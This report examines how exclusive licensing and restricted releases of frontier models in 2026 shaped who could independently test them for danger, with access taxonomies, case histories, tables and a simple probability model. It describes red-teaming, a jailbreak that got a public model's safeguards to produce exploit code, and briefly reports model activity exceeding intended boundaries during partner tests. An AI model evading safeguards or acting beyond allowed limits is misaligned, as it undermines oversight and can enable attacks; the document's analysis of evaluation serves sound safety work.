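# Exclusive licensing of frontier AI models and the number of independent safety evaluators

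## What exclusive licensing restricts, and who counts as an independent evaluator

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or close to the best performance of its time. Its developer decides who may use it and on what terms. The developer may sign an exclusive licence, a contract that gives one firm, or a few, rights to the model that others do not get. It may also choose a restricted release, in which only organisations that the developer or a government has approved can use the model. These restrictions affect customers, competitors and a much smaller group, independent evaluators. Independent evaluators are outsiders who test models for danger, for example by checking whether a model could help a novice to make a biological weapon. Those who can in practice test a given model make up its evaluator pool. People disagree about whether restrictions shrink that pool or make its work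 easier.

### The GPT-3 licence

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3, then the largest language model, to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products and services. The word "exclusively" came from Microsoft, which used it in the headline of an announcement that also presented the deal as a way to democratise AI. Neither company disclosed the terms (InfoQ, 2020), so outsiders had to infer how far the exclusivity went.

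According to GeekWire, Microsoft's exclusive license meant that only Microsoft would get GPT-3's code and the technical advances behind it, but everyone else could still use the model through OpenAI's API (application programming interface). The API let a customer's program send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI had launched it in June 2020, had already received tens of thousands of applications to use it, and promised that the deal would change nothing for existing or future users.

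The reaction was still mostly hostile. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, tweeted that the company was "essentially captured by Microsoft" (Legal IT Insider, *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was more forgiving, arguing that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with the corporate labs and that Microsoft was better placed to do the licensing.

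The licence changed little for anyone who wanted to test GPT-3. A tester with API access in August 2020 had the same access in October. The deal made Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, the only outside company with access to the model's internals.

### Four things a developer can hold back

"Exclusive" is a poor guide to what outsiders lose, because a developer can withhold at least four things, in almost any combination.

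A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. This is the usual reason for offering an API instead. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to this arrangement, in which the developer allows controlled, arm's-length use of a model but keeps the model itself. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) records that GPT-3 had a structured access programme for researchers in universities, government and civil society.

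A developer can go further and deny outsiders any use of the model, which leaves them unable to test it. The restricted releases of 2026, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6, raise this problem in a way that GPT-3 did not.

Exclusive licensing can also restrict use without safeguards. Most people get a model with refusals, filters and usage limits, while a few selected users get a version with some of these lowered. The difference matters to testers because when a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, they can't tell from the refusal whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI (2026) gives some outside testers custom configurations with lowered safeguards so that they can measure a model's underlying hacking ability.

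The last is information about how the developer built the model and what it has already learned about the model, including training data, hidden instructions and internal test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies such disclosures as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. In one minimal disclosure, OpenAI assured METR, an outside evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not share those results. In a comprehensive disclosure, an evaluator reads the full internal reports and the transcripts of attempts to break the model.

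Charnock and colleagues also rightly treat time as a separate part of access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. Few testers can build a new test in a week, so most run tests they already have.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Researchers use terms from software testing to describe how much of a model a tester can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that most later work builds on.

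A tester with black-box access can only write inputs and read outputs. For example, they might ask a model the same dangerous question in fifty different wordings and count the refusals.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in a thousand attempts. A black-box tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). A tester who can read the probabilities can see the 0.1% on the first attempt.

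White-box access lets a tester see and alter a model's internals, including by further training. For example, a tester might train the model on a few hundred examples of compliant answers, then check whether it gives information it used to refuse to give. Developers can allow such deep testing without handing over the weights, although their critics and defenders both sometimes write as if they couldn't. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. They use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, data and internal findings, which are not part of the model.

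Researchers draw the borders between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count further training as white-box. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary further training on a tester's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for access to things like gradients (the signals that steer training) and custom training objectives. They class a model's raw written reasoning as black-box, whereas Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, class it as grey-box. When a developer announces that evaluators had "grey-box access", readers therefore need a list of what that access included to know what it means.

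*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum an auditor should have. It defends such testing on practical grounds, because a tester can question an AI system over and over, which nobody can do with a company's human recruiters, and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's architecture. This does not really conflict with the view of Casper and colleagues, who object that audits so often stop at that minimum.

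### Who does the testing

"Independent evaluator" covers people with quite different jobs, and a restriction that cripples one of them may barely trouble another.

Capability evaluators measure what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) distinguishes this work from red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave dangerously in order to find its flaws. Capability evaluators want the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task doesn't show whether it can do it, while red-teamers want them on so they can attack them. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, does both kinds of work and asks for two versions of a model, one as close as possible to what customers will get and one without safety filters or safety training.

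Security researchers look for flaws in the system around the model, such as a way to steal the weights or read other users' data. Some work under contract as penetration testers, who combine small weaknesses to break in. Others respond to bug bounties, which offer payment to anyone who finds a flaw. These researchers need permission as much as access, because their methods can look exactly like an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. A model that the public cannot use will also attract few bounty hunters.

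An auditor makes a structured check of a model, a company's practices or its claims against a stated standard. Much of this work may not involve prompting the model, so withheld information hurts auditors most. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have training records, minutes of board meetings and interviews with staff. They argue that risk also comes from how a company makes decisions, and that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

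Academic researchers choose their own questions and expect to publish the answers. They need affordable access, a model version that stays available long enough for someone else to repeat the experiment, and their university's approval. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offered AI access to academic and nonprofit researchers in September 2026, six of them run by frontier AI companies. Five of the ten accepted only certain types of institution. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace and asked the university's IT department for clearance, as its policy required. Eighteen days later, the department had sent an automatic ticket but had not made a decision.

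Government institutes test models to help states anticipate developments in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute began work in November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of frontier systems' safety. The international network of institutes was founded a year later, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American institutes test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed.

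None of these job titles guarantees independence, which depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays, and who controls what the evaluator publishes. In 2020, Microsoft was separate from OpenAI and could see more of GPT-3 than any academic, but it was hardly a disinterested judge because it was a major investor with products to build on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, but rivals have different motives from investors. SecureBio takes money from some developers to cover its costs, but it discloses this and gives developers no power to remove unfavourable findings.

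Developers and their critics also want different things from outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise, "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, distrusts developers' claims. In a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Chowdhury objected that companies write their own tests and grade themselves. An evaluator who helps a developer check its work may be of little use to someone who distrusts the developer.

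### Two hypotheses, four measurements

Releasing a model only to approved organisations could make its safety evaluation worse or better than general release would. The pessimistic hypothesis is that the evaluators are fewer and more alike in expertise, methods and ties to the developer, so dangerous flaws go unfound. The optimistic hypothesis is that a small vetted group catches more of the flaws that matter, because it gets deeper access than any developer would give to strangers, handles its findings more safely, and knows that it is responsible for the testing.

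There are two decent reasons to take the pessimistic view seriously. First, nobody can try every input, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box results depend on which techniques a tester uses, so testers with different habits may find different flaws. Second, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* warns of corporate favouritism when developers pick their own researchers, and proposes letting universities, governments or civil society groups choose them.

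Optimists can point out that giving testers access has drawbacks. A tester who can retrain a model and probe its filters learns how to defeat them, which is knowledge an attacker would want. Each tester also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues list these problems but argue that developers can probably manage them with methods from other industries. Optimists can also point to results from small groups of evaluators. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with the American and British institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems, though this deserves some discount because it is a developer's account of its own partners.

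In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries during recent tests by two outside partners. This case is less comfortable for both camps. Carefully choosing who gets access did not prevent the incidents, though optimists can reply that wider access would have led to more of them.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same release, which could, for example, lose forty useful amateurs and gain two excellent teams. The comparison also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If it would have kept the model entirely in-house, even a short list of approved testers enlarges the pool of evaluators.

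A single score can't capture oversight, because the number of evaluators and their variety need separate measures. The number should include only people who can run a test. Lavinda's unanswered ticket shows how an award can count as access before the intended research has clearance. Variety matters because ten evaluators who run the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions) will mostly share its blind spots. Under the international network's guidance, most evaluators would begin by surveying public benchmarks, which is sensible for each of them but can make them all alike.

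Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few had more. Evaluators with deeper access can also be less independent. A developer's own engineers can see everything but are not independent, while an outsider with a paid account has no ties to the developer and sees only the model's outputs. If a developer replaces forty testers on a public API with two teams that it pays and gives internal access, it reduces the number of evaluators and probably their variety, increases the depth of access, and puts independence in doubt.

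## The restricted releases of 2026 and who was let in

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each finished a model that only approved organisations could use at first. Safety evaluators mostly got access under separate arrangements from customers, which often began before launch. Tracking the two groups separately therefore makes it easier to work out how the restrictions affected the evaluator pool.

### Claude Mythos Preview

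On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners that got access: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

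Members were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own and open-source code for flaws or simulating attacks on their systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for them. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The names stayed private, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*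 (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join at any point, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

These criteria select the owners of important software. A university group that wants to know whether the model deceives its users would not meet them, because it owns no such software. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that independent researchers who look for software flaws also got no access and had to use public models, which changed where they looked. Anthropic listed "safety testers" among the groups it would prioritise in later expansions, which suggests that the first two rounds admitted few of them.

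Independent evaluators did test Mythos Preview. Mosk cites results from Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and academic researchers, all showing that the model was much better at hacking than its publicly available rivals. The pool of evaluators was small, but it included two government bodies that had no products to build on the model.

### Anthropic's reasons

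Anthropic's case for the restriction began with the thousands of previously unknown flaws the model had found in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

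The same skill helps attackers by making attacks cheaper and less dependent on expertise. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards, so it wanted defenders to have a head start. Defenders needed the time because finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. By June, members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and patching them was now the slow part.

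Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a public release. A request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person asking intends to fix it or exploit it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, published on launch day, the independent developer Willison (2026) noted that calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, but thought the caution was probably justified. Willison had no access to the model but could "live with" the restriction. Willison traced the OpenBSD fix to its source and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. Willison also cited an Anthropic experiment in which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos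 Preview did so 181 times.

This is a good argument against giving the model to everyone, but a weaker one against admitting a few more evaluators to a programme that already had about 200 members. Still, each new member adds another set of credentials that thieves could steal.

### Three days of Claude Fable

By 9 June Anthropic thought its safeguards were ready, and it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, went to Glasswing members.

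Anthropic said fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered a switch to Opus, and admitted the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. It blocked most biology topics because it worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and because Mythos-class models had beaten specialised ones at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

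Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers, developers and policy experts were complaining within hours about a limit that Anthropic had disclosed in one paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

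The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). With their prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but if its comparison is right, the government withdrew Fable over capabilities that other models already had.

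Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had confirmed the change. Fable had been on sale for three days before it was taken off, and it returned to the public nearly three weeks later, on 1 July.

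This set an awkward precedent for evaluators. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had all tried to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, one outside finding had led to the public losing the chance to test the model. Read literally, the ban on "any foreign national" also covers most of the AI Security Institute's staff. Anthropic did respond by opening a new route for security researchers, inviting them to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

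### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to stagger the release while the government tested the model. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because they thought GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos 5 (Quartz, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review, in which developers could offer the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners got it, but officials had not finished working out the details.

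On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the largest, to about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put it more strongly in a memo to employees, reported by The Information, which said the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

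OpenAI had its own security reasons for moving in stages. Sol was its best model yet at cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the threshold for cyber risk in its safety rules. OpenAI added that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. It also wanted to use the preview to check whether those safeguards hindered legitimate work.

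But OpenAI did not want the government to choose its customers. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, a list that does not include independent evaluators. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes an X post in which Altman said more bluntly that extensive safety testing was fine, but not "the government picking the customers".

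The restriction lasted 13 days. Quartz reported that the administration approved a general release on 9 July, after CAISI had evaluated the model and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them was a safety evaluator. It did say that third-party testers had attacked the model before the preview and would continue during it. METR also tested a version without safeguards before release. Evaluators with good connections therefore lost little. The others lost 13 days, during which the government made its decision about the public release, so they had no test results of their own to offer.

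### One model under two names

Anthropic kept the split between Fable and Mythos but has since adjusted both sides. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% but kept them for work such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested its earlier models, out of the pre-release tests of the next version, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first such omission for an Anthropic model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported the same. Even a government institute can lose access from one version to the next if that access depends on the developer's goodwill.

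The current pair dates from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they share an underlying model and a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, but when its safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model usually answers. Mythos 5.2 is for vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps data from both models for 30 days to look for misuse.

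In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access with three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, including the independent bug hunters whom Glasswing left out, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Individual applicants must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

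Red Team Access, for simulated attacks and writing attack tools, is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 people in each. A small testing firm without industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Specialized Access covers up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Glasswing's members moved into this tier. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the American government and sets no deadline for an answer. Something close to customer-by-customer approval has therefore continued after the GPT-5.6 preview.

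Access is much wider than under Glasswing. But the programme is for people who use Claude to test other software, not for safety evaluators who want to test Claude itself. Approval lifts only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards would still block a team measuring whether Mythos could help someone make a biological weapon. That team would need the life sciences programme or a private arrangement with Anthropic.

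### The model access gap

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay written around the time of these events in mid-2026, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between the models a developer's employees can use and those available to outsiders such as safety researchers and auditors. It lists five causes, from most to least worrying in its author's view, and the releases of 2026 include examples of most of them.

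The first kind of restriction is non-release, where the developer never offers its best model to outsiders, or offers it only to partners in other lines of work. Mythos Preview is the clearest case, because Anthropic did not plan to release it generally and most of the partners it chose had joined to secure software.

The next cause is delay. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after it reached its first partners, and the first public model of Mythos Preview's class came nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. The author expects such delays to matter more as AI speeds up AI research. A three-month delay would leave outsiders behind by a constant factor if that speed-up grew exponentially, and by a rising factor if it grew faster. In the author's illustration, which borrows numbers from a forecasting model, insiders in February 2029 do software research 84 times as fast as they could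 without AI, while outsiders with three-month-old models do it only 9 times as fast. The author concedes that this overstates the gap, because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less.

The third issue is safeguards, and here the essay understates the problem. It says that no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining about refusals, but several did so in the comments. One said that cyber safeguards had been a "huge issue" for their research on controlling AI systems, even with the older Opus 4.8. A METR employee wrote that always working under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. Another commenter reported that Apollo, also an outside evaluator, had no version of Fable without the classifiers that restrict such research. Developers had programmes for lifting cyber safeguards, but the commenter knew of none for lifting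 these classifiers.

Cost has become less of an obstacle. A test that uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens would have cost $5,000 at Mythos Preview's list price, and costs $1,600 with Mythos 5.2. Glasswing's members had credits to cover such bills, unlike academics without grants.

The last category is elicitation tools, methods that get the best performance out of a model, such as further training on a particular kind of task. The published terms of Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program don't include further training. The author doubts that this matters much to outsiders who only want to use a model for their own work, but a commenter pointed out that it matters much more to people who study the model itself, as evaluators do.

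Outsiders can't measure the gap precisely, partly because evaluators do not always disclose their access. The METR employee said that METR had made no public statements about its access beyond its published evaluations. The last column of the table therefore lists only testing that a developer, researcher or news organisation has made public.

| Period in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who could test it, and in what form |
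|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 April | Mythos Preview | Twelve launch partners and over 40 others; about 150 more from 2 June | Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI and some academic researchers; no access for independent bug hunters |
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | The public | Anyone, with safeguards on; before launch, the British institute, the American government and private organisations |
| 9–12 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing members | Members, with cyber safeguards off, for defensive work |
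| 12 June – 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn | Nobody at first; some American organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards |
| 26 June – 9 July | GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners, with government approval | CAISI and OpenAI's outside red-teamers; METR, before release, without safeguards |
| From 1 July | Fable 5, restored | The public | Anyone, with safeguards on |
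| From 9 July | GPT-5.6, general release | The public | Anyone, with safeguards on |
| By 9 September | Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organisations | The British institute had no part in pre-release tests |
| From 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Anyone with a paid plan | Anyone with a paid plan, with safeguards on |
| From 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams, individual security researchers and life scientists | Approved security applicants, with only the cyber safeguards reduced; life scientists through a separate programme |

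## How the number and variety of evaluators affect what is found

Each of the restricted models of 2026 had only a handful of known outside testers. A model on general release can attract far more, but more testers help only if they find flaws that a smaller group would miss.

### How many outsiders test models

The largest count of outside evaluations covers social harms such as bias. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) searched for published evaluations of general-purpose models on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Between July and October 2025 they collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources published afterward.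 Outsiders alone produced 211 of the 248, or 85%. Developers alone produced 17, and the other 20 came from developers who tested their own models alongside other companies'.

The team scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and put it in context). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. The search method probably explains part of this gap, because the team mostly limited outsiders' reports to peer-reviewed papers but counted developers' blog posts and press releases. The scores measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was.

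Outside evaluations also had gaps. Almost none covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, because only developers know whom they hire and what they pay. Only 8% of developers' own reports mentioned these conditions. Outsiders also preferred popular models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones.

The count by Reuel and colleagues suggests what would be lost if a model were restricted, although they did not compare public models with restricted ones. If a developer never releases a model publicly, only approved organisations can evaluate it, and most of Glasswing's members joined to secure software. Readers would be left with the developer's own, less detailed report. The models affected would also be the ones outsiders most want to study, since the best models tend to be famous.

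The figure of 211 excludes tests for dangerous capabilities. The team left out reports by the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research because subjects such as biosecurity were outside its scope. The best records for those subjects are system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, and the same outsiders often evaluated models from different developers.

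Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, lists the organisations that tested each company's flagship model before release.

| Flagship model | Named outside testers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1: AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 5: AI Security Institute, Apollo, CAISI, Irregular, SecureBio |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 3: Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
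| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8: Apollo, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design, HandshakeAI, Irregular, ScaleAI, SecureBio |
| Flagships of xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None |

The 17 entries belong to only 12 organisations. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour, tested three of the four models. The British institute, SecureBio and the security firm Irregular tested two each. More recent documents name many of the same evaluators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, and credits the British institute with tests of hacking and alignment. In September, Anthropic named METR as a tester of Fable 5.1, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers the hacking skills of a newer OpenAI model.

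More testers do not guarantee better testing. The index's expert panel gave Meta, with eight named testers, a D+ for risk assessment and Anthropic, with one, a C+, though the grade also covers internal tests and bug bounties. Some of Meta's eight helped design and interpret biological tests, which is useful but different from searching a model for flaws.

Counts also depend on what companies disclose. Google named three outside testers in 2026, but it did not name them individually the year before, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The change may therefore reflect more openness rather than more testing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how well they explained the context of the tests. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were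 chosen and paid. Without those details, readers can't tell from the number of tests how thorough they were.

### A simple model of who finds a flaw

A little probability shows when many weak testers beat a few strong ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each evaluator has probability *p* of finding it. If *n* evaluators search independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If ten evaluators each have a 20% chance, at least one would find it 89% of the time.

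Evaluators who share methods and benchmarks are not that independent. Call a group like this a community, and suppose that with probability *b* the flaw lies in a blind spot that everyone in the community shares. Otherwise its *n* members search independently as before. The community then misses the flaw with probability

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the blind spots of different communities are unrelated, multiplying their chances of missing the flaw gives the chance that everybody misses it.

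Let *b* be 0.3. A developer that restricts its model admits three evaluators with deep access, all from one community. Each has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. All three miss it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5^3 = 0.39, so at least one finds it 61% of the time.

A developer that releases its model instead gets 200 API users, in five communities of 40. Each user has only a 2% chance of finding a flaw that their community is able to detect. One community misses the flaw with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.98^40 = 0.61, and all five miss it with probability 0.61^5, or about 0.09. The 200 users therefore find it 91% of the time.

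| Who searches (*b* = 0.3) | Chance that someone finds a flaw visible to all of them |
|---|---|
| 3 deep evaluators, one community | 61% |
| 3 deep evaluators, each from a different community | 73% |
| 200 API users, one community | 69% |
| 200 API users, five communities of 40 | 91% |
| The same 200 users in five communities, with *p* cut from 2% to 0.5% | 49% |
| The first team of 3 plus the five communities (unrelated blind spots) | 97% |

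The variety of evaluators has a large effect on whether they find the flaw. Putting all 200 users in one community cuts their chance of finding it from 91% to 69%. The deep team could add any number of like-minded colleagues and never exceed 70%, because 30% of the time the flaw is in their shared blind spot. Choosing three people from different communities raises the team's chance to 73%. A developer that can admit only a few evaluators should therefore care how different they are from one another. OpenAI says it works to support a diverse group of assessors, and its five for GPT-5.5 together covered biology, hacking and deception.

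The crowd's 91% chance of finding a flaw applies only to flaws that a user can detect through the API, and it has no chance of finding the rest. If the deep team finds both kinds equally well, the crowd does better only when more than about 67% of flaws are detectable this way (0.61 ÷ 0.91). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that tests of outputs alone miss some risks, but that does not show whether the detectable share is above or below 67%.

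That threshold depends heavily on the size of the blind spots. With no shared blind spots (*b* = 0), 89% of flaws must be visible to the crowd for it to beat the deep team. If each community overlooks 60% of flaws, the threshold falls to 49%. The crowd's skill matters just as much. If each of the 200 users has only a 0.5% chance of finding a given visible flaw, they lose to the deep team even when every flaw is visible to them.

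### What bug bounties show about crowds

Bug bounties are decades old and offer the best available record of how crowds search for flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs reported. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory that each researcher has a different mix of skills, finds the bugs those skills can uncover, and then stops finding new ones.

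This is better than the simple model predicts, in which each extra tester adds less than the one before. But it is a correlation across programmes, and companies with more or buggier software may attract more researchers. Maillart and colleagues point out that invitation-only programmes pay to select their researchers and have a smaller pool.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) has better evidence on blind spots. It covers 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. The types of flaw they reported differed significantly from those that internal teams found, as you would expect if the two groups have different blind spots. The flaws outsiders reported also differed from the ones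 that attackers exploited, so some of their work went into problems that attackers were less likely to use.

The same data give a rough check on the invented 2% chance. In the example, about 80% of the flaws that the crowd found would have at least two finders. In the real data, a second person reported between 4% and 12% of flaws, depending on the browser and version. To match the 9% for Chromium's stable releases, each of the 200 users would need only about a 0.1% chance of finding a given flaw, and the crowd would find it about 15% of the time.

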